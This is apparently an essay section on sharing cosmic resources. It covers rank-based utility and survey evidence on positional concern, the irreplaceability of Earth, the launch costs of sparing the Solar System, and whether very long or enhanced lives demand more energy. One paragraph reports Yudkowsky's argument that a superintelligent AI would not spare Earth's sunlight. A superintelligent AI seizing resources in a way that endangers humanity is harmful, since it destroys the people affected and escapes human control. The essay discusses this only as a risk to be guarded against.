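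Suppose people care only about rank. Let each person's utility be the fraction of other people who have less than they do, counting half of those who have the same amount. If n people all have different amounts, their utilities are 0, 1/(n − 1), 2/(n − 1) and so on up to 1. These add up to n/2, so the average is always one half. Anyone who moves up a place pushes someone else down, so the total for 8.3 billion people is 4.15 billion whether they share one star or all 2 × 10^21.

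Now suppose a person's utility depends only on c/m, where c is what they have and m is the average. Doubling everyone's share doubles both c and m, so the ratio stays the same and nobody is better or worse off.

Dividing the resources differently can still change people's combined utility. If utility is ln(c/m), two people with one star and three stars have a combined utility of about −0.29. Giving them two stars each would raise it to zero, while doubling what each person started with would leave it unchanged.

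Most people presumably care about both what they have and how it compares with what others have. A simple utility function that combines the two is u = ln c − s ln m, where s measures how much the comparison matters. If s is 0, this is the logarithmic function used earlier for people who care only about their own resources. If s is 1, it is ln(c/m). Multiplying everyone's resources by k adds (1 − s) ln k to each person's utility, so the benefit of shared growth shrinks as s rises.

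### What people choose in surveys

Solnick and Hemenway (1998), in *Is more always better?*, asked people to choose between two imaginary worlds to test how much they care about rank. In the first, you have twice as much as others. In the second, you have twice as much as in the first, but less than everyone else. According to Harvard Magazine, they surveyed 257 staff, faculty and students at Harvard's School of Public Health. When the question was about income, 48% chose the first world, where they had less money but more than others.

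The blog Overcoming Bias quotes a similar survey in which about 33% of people chose to earn $50,000 while others earned $25,000, rather than $100,000 while others earned $200,000. When all the amounts were four times as high, 48% chose the lower income that was more than others earned.

In both questions, choosing the richer world doubles your income and multiplies everyone else's by eight. Under the formula, someone should refuse if s ln 8 is greater than ln 2, or s is above one third. Since the ratios are the same, the same people should refuse each time. The rise in refusals from 33% to 48% suggests either that extra income is worth less at high incomes than the logarithm implies, or that people care more about rank once they are comfortable. In either case, rank might matter more to people who own stars than to us.

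Rank matters much more for some goods than for others. Overcoming Bias' *Mea Culpa*, a summary of several surveys, reports that Solnick and Hemenway found physical attractiveness and intelligence among the most positional goods and holiday time the least. In a 2005 survey they found health and safety among the least positional. This is encouraging for the compromise, because good health would be a large part of a lavish life. But people in that 2005 survey were more likely to choose rank for public goods than for private ones, so communities might compete even if their members did not.

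Behringer, Endres and van Treeck (2024), in *Revisiting Positional Choice*, asked similar questions of 1,552 people in Germany and let them say they had no preference. The income question offered a choice between €3,000 a month while others received €2,000 and €4,000 while others received €6,000. About 33% chose the lower income that put them ahead of others, while 25% chose rank for leisure and 16% for debt. Only a minority chose rank on any of the six topics, though for their children's IQ more people chose rank than the higher score. People who said they often compared themselves with others were more likely to choose rank on every topic except debt, which supports the usual interpretation of these answers.

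*Feeling Rich or Looking Rich?* (Bottan, Perez-Truglia and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments on how much people value rank, with a total of 4,934 Americans. Some experiments were about income and others about school grades or car safety. In the income experiments, participants chose between pairs of situations that differed in their own income, the country's average income, and what others believed their income to be. In the researchers' preferred version, participants predicted what most others would choose and earned a bonus if they were right, because people may be embarrassed to admit that they care about status. Their answers implied that people would give up 0.164% of their income to lower the country's average income by 1%, and 0.259% to make others think they were 1% richer.

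If we ignore what others believe, the first result corresponds to an s of about 0.16. Doubling everyone's income would then be worth about 84% as much to each person as doubling only their own. This is an average, and participants varied widely. Some would have paid to make their peers richer, and Bottan and colleagues suggest that these people expected a richer society to have better public services.

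All of these choices were hypothetical, and how researchers ask the question affects the answers. Without the bonus for accurate predictions, participants in the American study preferred on average to look poorer. *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* argues that answers depend on the structure of the survey and that real choices show an interest in real income, not relative income. But Bottan and colleagues cite some real behaviour that suggests people do care about relative income, such as moving to areas with lower average incomes and buying status goods to signal wealth. The surveys are good evidence that many people care about rank, but weaker evidence of how much they would sacrifice for it.

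### Whom people compare themselves with

Luttmer (2004), in *Neighbors as Negatives*, looked for the effect in people's reported happiness. He used a survey that questioned Americans in 1987–88 and again in 1992–94, and compared their answers on a seven-point scale with average earnings in their area of about 150,000 people. To avoid picking up local booms and slumps, he estimated each area's earnings from its mix of jobs and what those jobs paid in other states.

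In a simple version of Luttmer's analysis, happiness rose by 0.20 points for each unit of the logarithm of household income and fell by 0.20 points for each unit of the logarithm of average local income. If those figures were exactly right, s would be 1 and growth that reached everyone equally would make nobody happier. But Luttmer thought errors in measuring income had made its benefit look smaller than it was. Correcting for them roughly tripled his main estimate of that benefit and made it larger than the harm from neighbours' earnings. By the corrected estimates, people would gain if all incomes rose together, although the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant.

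People with richer neighbours also tended to worry more about money and argue about it more with their partners. The association with happiness was stronger among people who socialised with their neighbours, and it came almost entirely from neighbours with the same level of education. This suggests that comparison was responsible, but Luttmer could not randomly assign people to neighbourhoods.

In an experiment reported in *Which Reference Groups Matter and How?*, Xu, Metsälampi and colleagues (2025) told randomly chosen people from a sample of about 6,600 Finns where their income ranked among people of the same age, education, occupation or municipality, or in the whole country. Learning their rank in one of the narrower groups strongly affected how satisfied people were with their income, while learning their national rank had a small and statistically insignificant effect. The effects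 on satisfaction with life as a whole were weaker and less certain.

That seems to conflict with the finding by Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues that national income rank predicts well-being better than income itself in most countries. Their study measured an association, though, and people who rank high nationally may also tend to rank high among their friends and colleagues. Frank argues that evolution would have produced a concern with local rank because people competed with those nearby for the remaining food during a famine.

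Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues also tested whether it matters how much more the people above you have. In most countries, they found no clear sign that it does. If it doesn't, two people earning $30,000 and $40,000 would matter as much to someone earning $20,000 as two people earning $40,000 and $50,000. If the same held for galaxies, someone with a thousand more than you would matter no more to you than someone with one more.

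### What rivalry would do to the compromise

If living people compare themselves only with each other, a larger human share does little to settle their rivalry. With logarithmic utility and no concern for rank (s = 0), getting all the stars under policy A instead of 0.01% under policy C adds 9.2 units to each person's utility. The gain falls to 7.7 units if s is 0.16 and to zero if s is 1. As a group, people who care about rank therefore have less reason to reject policy C.

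Each of them individually has strong reason to want more. Someone who got 10,000 times as much while everyone else's share stayed the same would gain the full 9.2 units for any value of s. The threat to an impartialist comes from individuals or small groups who try to get ahead of other people by claiming galaxies outside the human share.

In their essay for Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine people who want more galactic-scale art installations than a cosmic rival has. Under policy C each person would own 24 million stars, so an installation the size of the Milky Way would take about 4,200 people's shares. Together, such contests could use at most the 2 million galaxies in the human share. If the rivals could also claim the other 20 billion galaxies, each new installation would give someone a reason to build another, and the contest might consume everything.

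Rivals are easier to satisfy than collectors. A collector who wants as many galaxies as possible loses half of what they want by giving up half their collection. Two rivals who care only about who has more lose nothing if both give up half, so they could agree to a limit. Rivalry over weapons is harder to limit, because whoever falls behind might be conquered.

A rival who is already ahead might still object to limits on display. The economics paper *Cardinal Sins?* considers people who care how far ahead they are as well as who is ahead. It finds that the arrangement with the highest total welfare can leave the rich worse off than unrestricted competition would, because it makes them pay for the harm their spending does to those below. Limits would therefore be easier to agree on before anyone had gained a lead.

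Rivalry within the human share could be wasteful without ruining anyone's life. A family today that spent 90% of its income on status goods would go hungry, but someone who used 90% of their stars to try to outdo a neighbour would still have 2.4 million left for everything else. With logarithmic utility, they would lose 2.3 of their 73.6 units.

The argument changes if people compare themselves with whoever has the rest of the cosmos. The table assumes that living people have equal shares under policy C, and it counts ties as half in the fraction outranked.

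| Who else people compare themselves with | Fraction each person outranks | Holdings relative to the average |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% | 1 |
| 1,000 owners of all the other galaxies | Just under 50% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 × 10^45 digital minds using 272 watts each | Almost 100% | 3 × 10^31 to 1 |

A thousand owners are too few to affect anyone's rank much, but they leave everyone else with a ten-thousandth of the average share. If s is 0.16, comparison with that average lowers each person's utility by only about 1.5 units out of more than 60. If s is 1, it lowers utility by 9.2 units and might leave people feeling desperately poor even with 24 million stars each.

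If the resources went to an enormous population of frugal digital minds instead, each living person would be vastly richer than each of them. That might not help people who care more about intelligence than wealth, since the digital minds could be far more intelligent. If people saw the digital minds as one rival group rather than as individuals, they would notice that the group had 9,999 times as much as humanity.

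The evidence suggests that people compare themselves mainly with those around them, so most are unlikely to constantly measure themselves against minds in other galaxies. But the surveys covered comparisons with neighbours and fellow citizens, not with successors to humanity. People might also feel differently if the digital minds lived nearby.

### Whether people could avoid the contest

Equal shares would remove the most obvious reason for rivalry, but not everyone would welcome them, because those who now rank above the middle would lose their lead. According to the University of Vermont, a later survey by Sara Solnick found that Americans wanted to be "just ahead of the Joneses", which isn't possible for everyone at once.

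The result also depends on whether people compare their holdings with the average or by rank. Giving everyone 24 million stars on top of what they already own would make today's fortunes trivial, so everyone's holdings would be almost exactly average. But the order would stay the same, and a billionaire would still rank above a schoolteacher. Shares would soon become unequal anyway as some people saved and others spent. To keep them equal, a government would have to keep redistributing them or forbid people to trade.

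Wealth outside people's own circles would matter less to them if they compared themselves only with a small group. In Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Scott Alexander imagines the richest people moving to a gated world, so that the average person in the year 10,000 has never met anyone with a different level of wealth. That would help people who care about how far behind they are, but it would do less for those who care about rank, because dividing 8.3 billion people into groups of a hundred still leaves half of them in the lower half of their group.

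Small groups can do better if their members differ in how much they care about rank. Frank argues that this already happens at work, where the best workers in a firm accept wages below the value of what they produce in return for being near the top, and the weakest get wages above the value of what they produce in return for being near the bottom. Similarly, someone who wanted the grandest estate in a star system could give stars to neighbours who didn't care about rank, in exchange for their building smaller estates. The total amount of rank would stay the same, but more of it would go to those who wanted it.

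Many separate contests could go further, because people can care most about the ones they do well in. If one of two neighbours is the better musician and the other the better gardener, each can come first in the contest that matters to them. The average can then rise above one half. These contests need not use many resources, since being a chess champion, for example, doesn't require a larger share of the stars.

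However, people may want admiration from outside their own contest. In their study of income, Bottan and colleagues estimated that privately knowing you are richer than others is at most 19% as important as having others see you as richer. The world's best player of a game nobody respects may get little satisfaction from winning. Alexander's suggestion that people could live in virtual worlds where they are the richest person has a similar problem. If the other inhabitants are not conscious, nobody real admires the winner. If they are conscious, someone has to put up with being at the bottom, unless the designers create minds that do not care about rank.

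Existing people's concern for rank might also weaken. Keynes expected that once society no longer needed people to accumulate wealth, it would come to see the love of money for its own sake as "a somewhat disgusting morbidity". He thought some people would still chase wealth, but the rest would no longer have to applaud them. If people want rank mainly for how others see them, losing that applause could remove much of the reward.

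Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues provide some support for the idea that culture affects how much people care about rank. The link between income rank and well-being was over three times as strong in the most materialistic countries as in the least, and about 80% weaker in the countries with the highest civic engagement. Because countries differ in many other ways, these comparisons cannot show that encouraging people to volunteer, for example, would make them care less about rank.

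Frank gives a reason to expect only partial success. He describes evidence that gaining or losing local rank is linked to changes in serotonin and testosterone, and suspects that our brains evolved to care about rank. Future technology might alter this concern directly, but the people who most want to outrank others would probably be the least willing to volunteer. Even a few of them could claim many galaxies if nothing stopped them. A firm limit on what anyone may take from outside the human share would protect the rest of the cosmos without requiring these people to change.

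## Earth, the Solar System and nearby stars as goods that cannot be replicated

Some of the places people care about most lie inside the human share, and nobody can make more of them. Limiting claims outside that share would not help two people who both want to live in the same valley. Earth and its surroundings are special because of their history and location, and because expansion into space has to start there.

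Life evolved on Earth, and everyone's ancestors lived and died here. Engineers might one day build a planet with the same mountains and forests, but they could not give it that past, so this kind of scarcity is permanent.

Location matters because signals take time to travel. Someone on Earth who sends a question to the Moon waits at least 2.6 seconds for a reply, and a reply from the nearest star would take eight and a half years. People who want to stay in touch with most of humanity therefore have to live near it. Closeness could matter even more to digital minds, since the wait for a reply from the Moon would feel like 43 minutes to a mind running a thousand times faster than ours. But the best-connected place depends on where others live, so it would change if most of humanity moved to another star.

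Whoever controls the Solar System's energy and materials can also launch probes before anyone else, because all of humanity's industry is there. That advantage would fade once there was industry around other stars.

### How much there is nearby

Earth has about 14.9 billion hectares of land. An equal division among 8.3 billion people would give each person 1.8 hectares, a square about 134 metres on a side. Leaving out Antarctica reduces this to 1.6 hectares, and much of the remaining land is desert or mountain.

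Living space in general is much less scarce. If people turned half of the asteroid belt into rotating habitats, using ten tonnes for each square metre of floor, everyone alive could have roughly 1,400 hectares, or 800 times their share of Earth's land. Ten tonnes is about the mass of the air above each square metre of Earth. Anyone who wanted a large farm could easily have one, but they might not be able to have a particular farm on Earth, such as their grandparents'.

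Nearby stars are scarce too. There are about 0.004 stars per cubic light year in our part of the galaxy. A sphere with a radius of 1,000 light years has a volume of about 4.2 billion cubic light years, so at that density it would contain about 17 million stars.

| Distance from Earth | Stars, at most | People per star | Wait for a reply from the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 light years | 17 | 490 million | 20 years |
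| 100 light years | 17,000 | 490,000 | 200 years |
| 1,000 light years | 17 million | 490 | 2,000 years |

The largest of these counts is too high, because the Milky Way is a fairly thin disc and stars become sparser above and below its middle. If the density falls by a factor of about 2.7 for every 1,000 light years from the middle of the disc, there are about 12 million stars within 1,000 light years of Earth, or one for every 700 people.

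On the same assumption, giving everyone a star would take all the stars in the disc within about 18,000 light years of Earth, or somewhat less if we allow for the higher density towards the galaxy's centre. One star each is a tiny fraction of the endowment, but most people's stars would be thousands of light years away.

People who want to stay in contact with Earth forever also have fewer galaxies to choose from, 55 rather than 20 billion. Ord calculates that in about 150 billion years, the expansion of space will cut off our Local Group, a cluster of 55 galaxies held together by gravity, from all the others.

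### What people would trade for Earth

These shortages matter less if people want different places. In an essay on moral trade for Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill mention that some groups might value the Solar System's resources for their own sake, while others might not care where their resources are.

Distant galaxies could be cheap if they were auctioned. The world's assets are worth about $500 trillion. If the 20 billion reachable galaxies together sold for that much, each would cost $25,000. If they sold for less than 1% of that, or under $250 each, a later government might decide that the buyers had paid almost nothing and cancel the sales. The price of a galaxy might therefore be between $250 and $25,000.

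People's tastes would determine where in that range it fell. Some buyers would value a galaxy 10 billion light years away almost as much as one 5 million light years away, and others would pay more for the nearer one. People who wanted to live traditional lives might consider both nearly worthless compared with land on Earth. Buyers who wanted to exchange messages with home could choose from only about 2.5 billion galaxies, an eighth of the total. If those galaxies alone were worth as much as all the world's assets, each would cost $200,000.

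These prices are only illustrative. They are based on the assumption that today's investments will keep their share of a vastly larger economy, but new technology or a change of government could make those investments almost worthless. The argument for trade depends only on the difference in tastes.

Suppose everyone starts with 1.8 hectares of Earth and 2.4 galaxies, their equal share of both. Half want only land and half want only galaxies. If they trade everything they don't want, each person in the first group ends up with 3.6 hectares and each person in the second with 4.8 galaxies. Nobody gives up anything they value, and a hectare trades for about 1.3 galaxies.

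Trade helps much less if most people want the same thing. If nine people in ten want land, each of them ends up with only 2 hectares, and the price rises to 12 galaxies per hectare. The few who want galaxies get 24 each. Giving everyone more galaxies would raise the price of land further, because it would not create more land.

Trade could even price people out of Earth if they don't own land to begin with. Imagine 100 people bidding for a valley. Ninety-nine of them have one unit of wealth each and would spend it all on living there. The other has a million units from ventures in space and would spend 1,000 of them, or 0.1%, on a holiday estate. Everyone else bids 99 units in total, so the holidaymaker gets 91% of the valley. The others get less than 0.1% each, although they care about it far more.

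The outcome would be different if the residents already owned the valley, because they could refuse to sell. An equal grant of galaxies would therefore protect landowners who want to stay on Earth much better than it would protect tenants. Even landowners might sell before they knew what a home on Earth would be worth, and a permanent sale would also affect their descendants. The post *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* raises a similar objection to permanent property rights in space.

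Giving everyone an unsellable right to live on Earth would prevent this. It would also block some mutually beneficial trades, so a society might let people lease the right for a limited time instead. Long lives would make it easier to take turns. If Earth had room for a billion residents at once, everyone alive could spend about 44 days a year there.

### Whether a perfect replica would do

People would compete less for Earth if they were content with copies. Suppose engineers could reproduce the whole planet exactly, and nine people in ten were happy to live on a replica. Each of the others could then have 18 hectares of the original.

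The philosopher G. A. Cohen gave a reason for wanting the original in his essay *Rescuing Conservatism*. He argued that we should be biased towards keeping valuable things that already exist, even if we could replace them with something slightly more valuable. Someone who would destroy a fine painting to replace it with a slightly better one considers only how much value each has, and misses the reason to cherish that particular painting. Cohen did not think we should always follow this bias, so a large enough improvement could justify the loss.

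He distinguished this from valuing something because of a personal connection to it. He had used the same eraser for decades and did not want to replace it with a better one, though he did not expect anyone else to care about it. People might value Earth in both ways, as a wonderful planet and as their home.

Cohen's argument gives people a stronger reason to preserve Earth than to live on it. One intact Earth is enough for any number of people who want it to survive. Someone who accepts the argument could live contentedly on a replica a thousand light years away, as long as nobody had destroyed the original to build it. Personal attachment is harder to accommodate, because people who love the same valley may all want to live there.

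Bostrom and Ord challenged this attitude in a 2006 paper on status quo bias, the tendency to prefer things as they are merely because we are used to them. They suggested a test in which anyone who thinks it would be bad either to increase or to reduce something should explain why its current level is the right one.

We can adapt the test to planets. Suppose astronomers discovered that Earth was a copy that aliens had made long before humans evolved, and that the original still existed in another galaxy. Few of us would want to move there. This suggests that we care about Earth because it is our home rather than because it is an original.

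Cohen could accept this, because he defended valuing what exists, whether or not it came first. On his view, the inhabitants of a copy have reason to cherish it. But the example shows that a replica could become irreplaceable to people who grew up on it. Competition for the original might therefore ease over generations, though that would not help people alive today who love the Earth they know.

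Someone who thinks welfare consists only of pleasure might object that moving people to a perfect replica of Earth in their sleep would not make them worse off, because they could not tell the difference. But if welfare consists of getting what one wants, those who wanted to stay on Earth would have lost something even if they never found out. Letting people choose whether to move to a replica avoids this problem.

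### Why impartialists need the Solar System

An impartialist has no reason to favour Earth for its history, except where that history affects welfare, and similar stars can support happy lives equally well. But the Solar System's energy and materials would launch the probes that reach all the other stars.

Armstrong and Sandberg argue that probes should fly directly to distant galaxies instead of hopping from star to star, since a longer journey takes more time but hardly any more energy. Every star humanity could reach would then be at most two or three stages from the first launch. The probes might need staging points outside the Milky Way, because dust within the galaxy could destroy them at high speed.

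With so few stages, goals would have little opportunity to change along the way, and Armstrong and Sandberg expect the founders to find the project easier to control centrally. Whoever controls the launch base might therefore decide how people or machines use most of the endowment. To an impartialist, that influence could be worth vastly more than the Sun's energy.

Launching the probes would not require material from Earth. Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm of solar collectors uses Mercury, which has about 0.01% of the mass of the planets. By their estimate, Mercury would contain enough uranium for about 20 tonnes per probe, even in the plan with the most probes. But Mercury has its own history and is no easier to replace than Earth, so using it would be a loss to anyone who wanted to preserve it.

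### What it would cost to spare Earth

Leaving Earth its sunlight would hardly slow the launch, because Earth intercepts so little of what the Sun emits. Armstrong and Sandberg's six-hour launch would take about 10 microseconds longer. If each probe carried a 500-ton self-copying machine instead of a 30-gram one, the launch would take 11,400 years, and the delay would still be less than three minutes.

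The collectors would also give off waste heat. If they absorbed nearly all of the Sun's light and radiated the energy equally in all directions, Earth would receive almost as much power from them as it now gets from the Sun. If a gap in the swarm also let normal sunlight reach Earth, the total would nearly double, which could raise temperatures by tens of degrees. The designers would have to direct the waste heat away from Earth.

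Moving heavy industry into space before it had grown as much as it could on Earth might cause a larger loss. Informal guesses of the resulting delay to the launch range from a month to three years.

Ord estimates that each year of such a delay would put about three galaxies out of reach. The affectable universe's radius of 16.5 billion light years is shrinking by about one light year per year, so its volume falls by about 3 parts in 16.5 billion each year, which Ord rounds to 1 part in 5 billion.

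| Delay | Galaxies lost | Fraction of the endowment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | A quarter of one | 1 in 60 billion |
| 3 years | 9 | 1 in 1.7 billion |
| 44 years | 130 | 1 in 110 million |
| 1 million years | 3 million | 0.02% |
| 1 billion years | 4 billion | 20% |

If each galaxy has 100 billion stars, losing three galaxies a year to delay means losing nearly 10,000 stars a second. An impartialist who gave up the Sun as a source of energy would lose only about as much as they would from a ten-thousandth of a second of delay. Sparing the Solar System would lose them a lot only if it delayed the launch for a long time.

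Leaving the whole Solar System alone and launching from Alpha Centauri, about 4.4 light years away, would cause roughly the 44-year delay in the table. To travel there at a tenth of the speed of light, a fission-powered probe would need a mass of less than 400 grams by Armstrong and Sandberg's rocket formula, including the 30-gram machine that copies itself. A one-gigawatt power station could produce the probe's kinetic energy in two days. If Alpha Centauri has enough rocky material, the machine could build the swarm there instead.

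A patient impartialist without rivals could thus treat another star as an almost perfect substitute for the Solar System, but one with rivals might not be able to wait 44 years, because someone else could launch first.

As Ord wrote in *The precipice* (2020), the relative loss is what matters, and it is slow. Anyone who shares that view should accept a year's delay if it raises the chance of a successful expansion, or the value of what people do in each galaxy, by more than 1 part in 5 billion. Agreeing to leave Earth alone could easily do that if it removed even a small risk of war.

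A superintelligent AI might not leave Earth its sunlight, even though that is a tiny fraction of the Sun's output. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky compares asking for this sunlight to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of a $170 billion fortune, and notes that Arnault would say no. *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, on the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a similar point. Most people could easily afford enough sugar to keep the nearest anthill well fed, but they don't buy it because they don't care about the ants. Earth's survival would therefore depend on whoever controlled the Sun's energy caring about it at least a little, or on someone else being able to hold them to an agreement.

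## Thought experiments about enhanced minds and very long lives

Someone who already has a home on Earth and doesn't care what others own might still want more resources to live longer. Extra mansions have steeply diminishing returns, but if energy keeps a person alive, twice the energy could sustain them for twice as many years. People might also become so much more intelligent that a share they once thought lavish seemed too small. Nobody has lived for a million years or expanded their mind a thousandfold, so most of the arguments rely on thought experiments.

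### How energy buys years

A LessWrong reply to *AI 2040*, posted in July 2026, argues that lifespan makes demand for resources close to linear. Living and thinking use up negentropy, roughly the capacity of matter and energy to do useful work. On this argument, the owner of one galaxy would live about a thousandth as long as the owner of a thousand galaxies, though still for an extremely long time.

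A star like the Sun gives off about 1.2 × 10^44 joules over its lifetime. If someone could store all of that energy, it would run a 100-watt human body for about 4 × 10^34 years. Under policy C, which reserves 0.01% of the endowment for living people, each person's 24 million stars would last 9 × 10^41 years. If living people took everything, each would have enough for 9 × 10^45 years, which is 10,000 times as long.

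Accidents would kill people long before they ran out of energy, unless life became much safer. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) estimates that people who kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, would live for 1,400 years on average. The Sun gives off enough energy for such a life in about a hundredth of a trillionth of a second.

Bostrom mentions that people who moved their minds onto computers and kept backups could live vastly longer. Suppose someone had eleven backups, each with a 0.07% chance of destruction per year, and replaced any that were lost. If the backups failed independently, all eleven would fail in the same year only about once in 5 × 10^34 years, and each extra backup would make such a loss about 1,400 times rarer. But a war or a software flaw could destroy them all at once.

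The argument also depends on almost perfect storage. If a store of E joules loses a fraction λ of its energy each year and its owner uses P joules a year, it lasts (1/λ) ln(1 + λE/P) years. Once the store is large, this lifetime grows only logarithmically with E.

| Stars per person | Years of life with perfect storage | Years if a billionth leaks away each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 × 10^34 | 59 billion |
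| 1,000 | 4 × 10^37 | 66 billion |
| 24 million (policy C) | 9 × 10^41 | 76 billion |
| 240 billion (everything) | 9 × 10^45 | 85 billion |

With that leak, policy C gives people 89% of the longest life they could have. Cold hydrogen or rock should last far longer, but perhaps not forever. Some theories predict that protons decay, and experiments have ruled out only average lifetimes below roughly 10^34 years for the best-tested kinds of decay. If protons lasted 10^36 years on average, a policy C share would support about 60% of the longest possible life. The linear argument is therefore strongest for shares much smaller than the ones in the proposal.

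### Whether a longer life is proportionally better

Even if doubling people's resources doubled how long they lived, they might not consider the longer life twice as good. Suppose you could have either 80 more healthy years for certain or a 1 in 5,000 chance of 800,000 years, with death tonight if you lose. The gamble gives 160 years on average, so anyone with a linear preference for years should take it, but presumably very few people would.

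The choice between policies C and A has the same form. Someone with linear preferences would give up a guaranteed 9 × 10^41 years for anything better than a 1 in 10,000 chance of 9 × 10^45 years. We may be bad at imagining such numbers, but people refuse the smaller gamble too. Living people's willingness to gamble is what matters when they bargain over space.

Some people also care less about the distant future simply because it is distant. Several of Bostrom's models discount the value of future years by 3% a year. At that rate, an endless life is worth about as much as 33 years at full value, and the first 150 years provide about 99% of that value. Other versions assume that each additional year of good life adds less value than the one before.

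Someone who discounts the future always does so from their current point in time. On their millionth birthday, they would value the next 33 years as much as they value the next 33 years now. A share that seems ample today could therefore leave the same person desperate for more when it is nearly gone.

The little evidence available from old age suggests that people go on wanting more life. In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom (2008) discusses a survey in which only 27% of people said they would like to live to 100 or beyond. Yet 64% said that reaching 100 would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and no alcohol. Bostrom suspects that the first question invited people to show that they had come to terms with death.

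He also cites a study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98. About 41% would not exchange any of their remaining time for a shorter life in excellent health, and another 28% would give up at most one month in twelve. These answers show no sign that people reach an age at which they have had enough of life, though wanting another year at 90 is very different from wanting one after a billion years.

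### Whether an endless life must become tedious

The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that everyone would eventually have had enough of living. His example was Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek. An elixir has kept her at 42 for 300 years, but her life has become cold and joyless, so she refuses another dose and dies.

Williams thought that people need categorical desires, which give them a reason to stay alive. Wanting to finish a novel might be one, but wanting to avoid toothache is not, because dying would also prevent it. He argued that if your character stayed much the same, you would eventually run out of categorical desires and be bored. If it kept changing, you might escape boredom, but the later life could have too little to do with whatever made you want to survive.

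John Martin Fischer replied in a 1994 paper, available in Polish as *Dlaczego nieśmiertelność nie jest taka zła*, that Williams had overlooked repeatable pleasures. Some pleasures do run out. Someone who climbs a mountain to prove that they can may not want to climb it again. But other pleasures return if people space them out and vary them, and Fischer saw no reason why they would stop doing so in an endless life.

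In *Immortality and Boredom* (2014), Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin distinguish wanting pleasures for oneself, such as those of food, music, art and sex, from wanting someone else, such as a child, to enjoy something. Desires about other people might be especially durable, since there could always be new people to care about.

1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) describes two further replies. A scientist who wants to understand the universe might never finish, and the same may be true of someone who wants to deepen friendships or become a better person. People might also forget that they had satisfied a desire and enjoy satisfying it again.

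Forgetting would reduce the energy a long life needs, as well as keeping it fresher. Suppose that keeping and using every memory took an extra 100 watts for each 1,000 years of age. One star could then power the mind for about 9 × 10^18 years, and a thousand stars could power it for only 32 times as long, because it would need more power as it aged. Someone who forgot their early life could avoid this increase, though they might wonder whether they were still living one long life or a series of shorter ones.

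The philosopher A. G. Gorman concludes in a 2016 paper that even the best version of Williams's argument supports only the weaker claim that, although a few people with unusual psychological features might enjoy immortality, nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. That is a good reason to refuse an immortality you can't escape, but a much weaker reason to refuse a large store of energy, because you could stop using it whenever you liked.

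The compromise becomes easier if Williams is right, because a small part of one star's energy would sustain anyone for longer than they would want to live. But if Fischer is right that a very long life can stay good, people living one would have a reason to want more energy.

### Interest and novelty in *Deep Utopia*

Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* (2024) asks what would make life worthwhile once technology had solved our practical problems. He distinguishes interest from enjoyment. A profound discovery can be interesting the first time but not the hundredth, and he expects that each further year of life would soon bring less interest than the one before.

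Enjoyment may last even through a very long life. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* quotes a passage suggesting that someone's 162,330th cup of tea, drunk on their 200th birthday, may be as good as one they drank a century earlier. Bostrom also compares a society with nothing important left to discover to "a living kaleidoscope", whose patterns keep changing although its rules stay the same.

A very long life need not run out of new experiences. A life of 4 × 10^34 years contains about 1.2 × 10^42 seconds. If experiences varied in just 140 ways, each with two possibilities, there would be enough combinations to make every second different. Most of the differences would be trivial and might not keep anyone interested. Bostrom is unsure whether a billion years would exhaust all possible art, but suggests that people could adjust what they find interesting and learn to notice finer distinctions.

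In an interview with Johnathan Bi, published as *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (2025), Bostrom said that "ignorance might become a scarce commodity." He suggested that people with very long lives could also ration their discoveries, leaving some mysteries unsolved for later, like rare bottles of champagne.

Suppose that year t of a life is worth a + b/t, where a is the value of renewable pleasures, such as tea, and b/t is the declining value of novelty, such as discovery. A life of T years is then worth about aT + b ln T. If only novelty counts (a = 0), a policy C share provides about 91% of the value of having everything. If a is even a billionth of b, the share provides only 0.01%, because over so many years the small, steady pleasures outweigh all the discoveries.

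In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom suggests that fulfilment may be satiable in a way that interest is not. How much this helps the compromise depends on how much fulfilment and interest each contribute to a good life. In a review of the book, Hammerton (2024) notes that Bostrom thinks intense pleasure and beauty might make up for a lack of meaning but doesn't explain how to weigh one kind of value against another.

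### What larger minds might want

Enhancement could open up goods that nobody can now enjoy, so people who say they have enough may not know what they are missing. In Bostrom's *Letter from Utopia*, an enhanced being tells a present-day human that their best moment resembles its own experience no more than the word "sun" in yellow ink resembles the real sun. In the 2008 paper, Bostrom compares us to children who cannot understand why adults care so much about romantic love.

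Bostrom also argues that gifted people do not seem to lose interest in improving. A hundred dollars means far less to a millionaire than to a poor person, but a talented musician often works harder at music than someone with little ability. He admits that this is anecdotal, and that talented people may have become talented because they cared more to begin with.

It is also poor evidence about demand for energy. All human brains run on roughly 20 watts, so a great musician's brain needs about as much power as anyone else's. An equal share of the Sun's output could power a mind that uses about two quadrillion times as much power as a human brain. Enhanced people might have vastly richer lives on less than one star each.

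Enhanced minds would need more resources if each increase in ability took a lot of energy. Suppose that doubling a mind's power used up its energy twice as fast but made each year of its life only 41% better. A smaller mind would then get more value from the same store of energy by living longer. If doubling the power instead made each year 2.8 times as good, a larger mind with a shorter life would get more value. Twice the energy could then produce 2.8 times as much value over the same number of years, so demand for energy would be even stronger than if value rose in proportion to it.

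The speed of light limits how large a mind can usefully grow. Near the Sun, 24 million stars occupy a region more than 2,000 light years across, so a mind spread among them would take over 2,000 years to pass a signal from one side to the other. A person could gather the stars' energy in one place, but a single mind would still become slower as it grew. Beyond some size, more resources might be useful only for living longer or making copies of oneself.

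Enhancement could also reduce the resources each person needs. Shulman and Bostrom point out that much of the brain processes detailed visual information, yet blind people seem to be just as aware as anyone else. A redesigned mind might leave out parts that contributed little to its welfare and live longer on the same energy.

### Changing what people want

People who could redesign their minds could also change their desires. They might remove boredom or learn to be content with one star. But Shulman and Bostrom warn that radical changes to a human psyche could destroy the person's identity or other things we value about being human.

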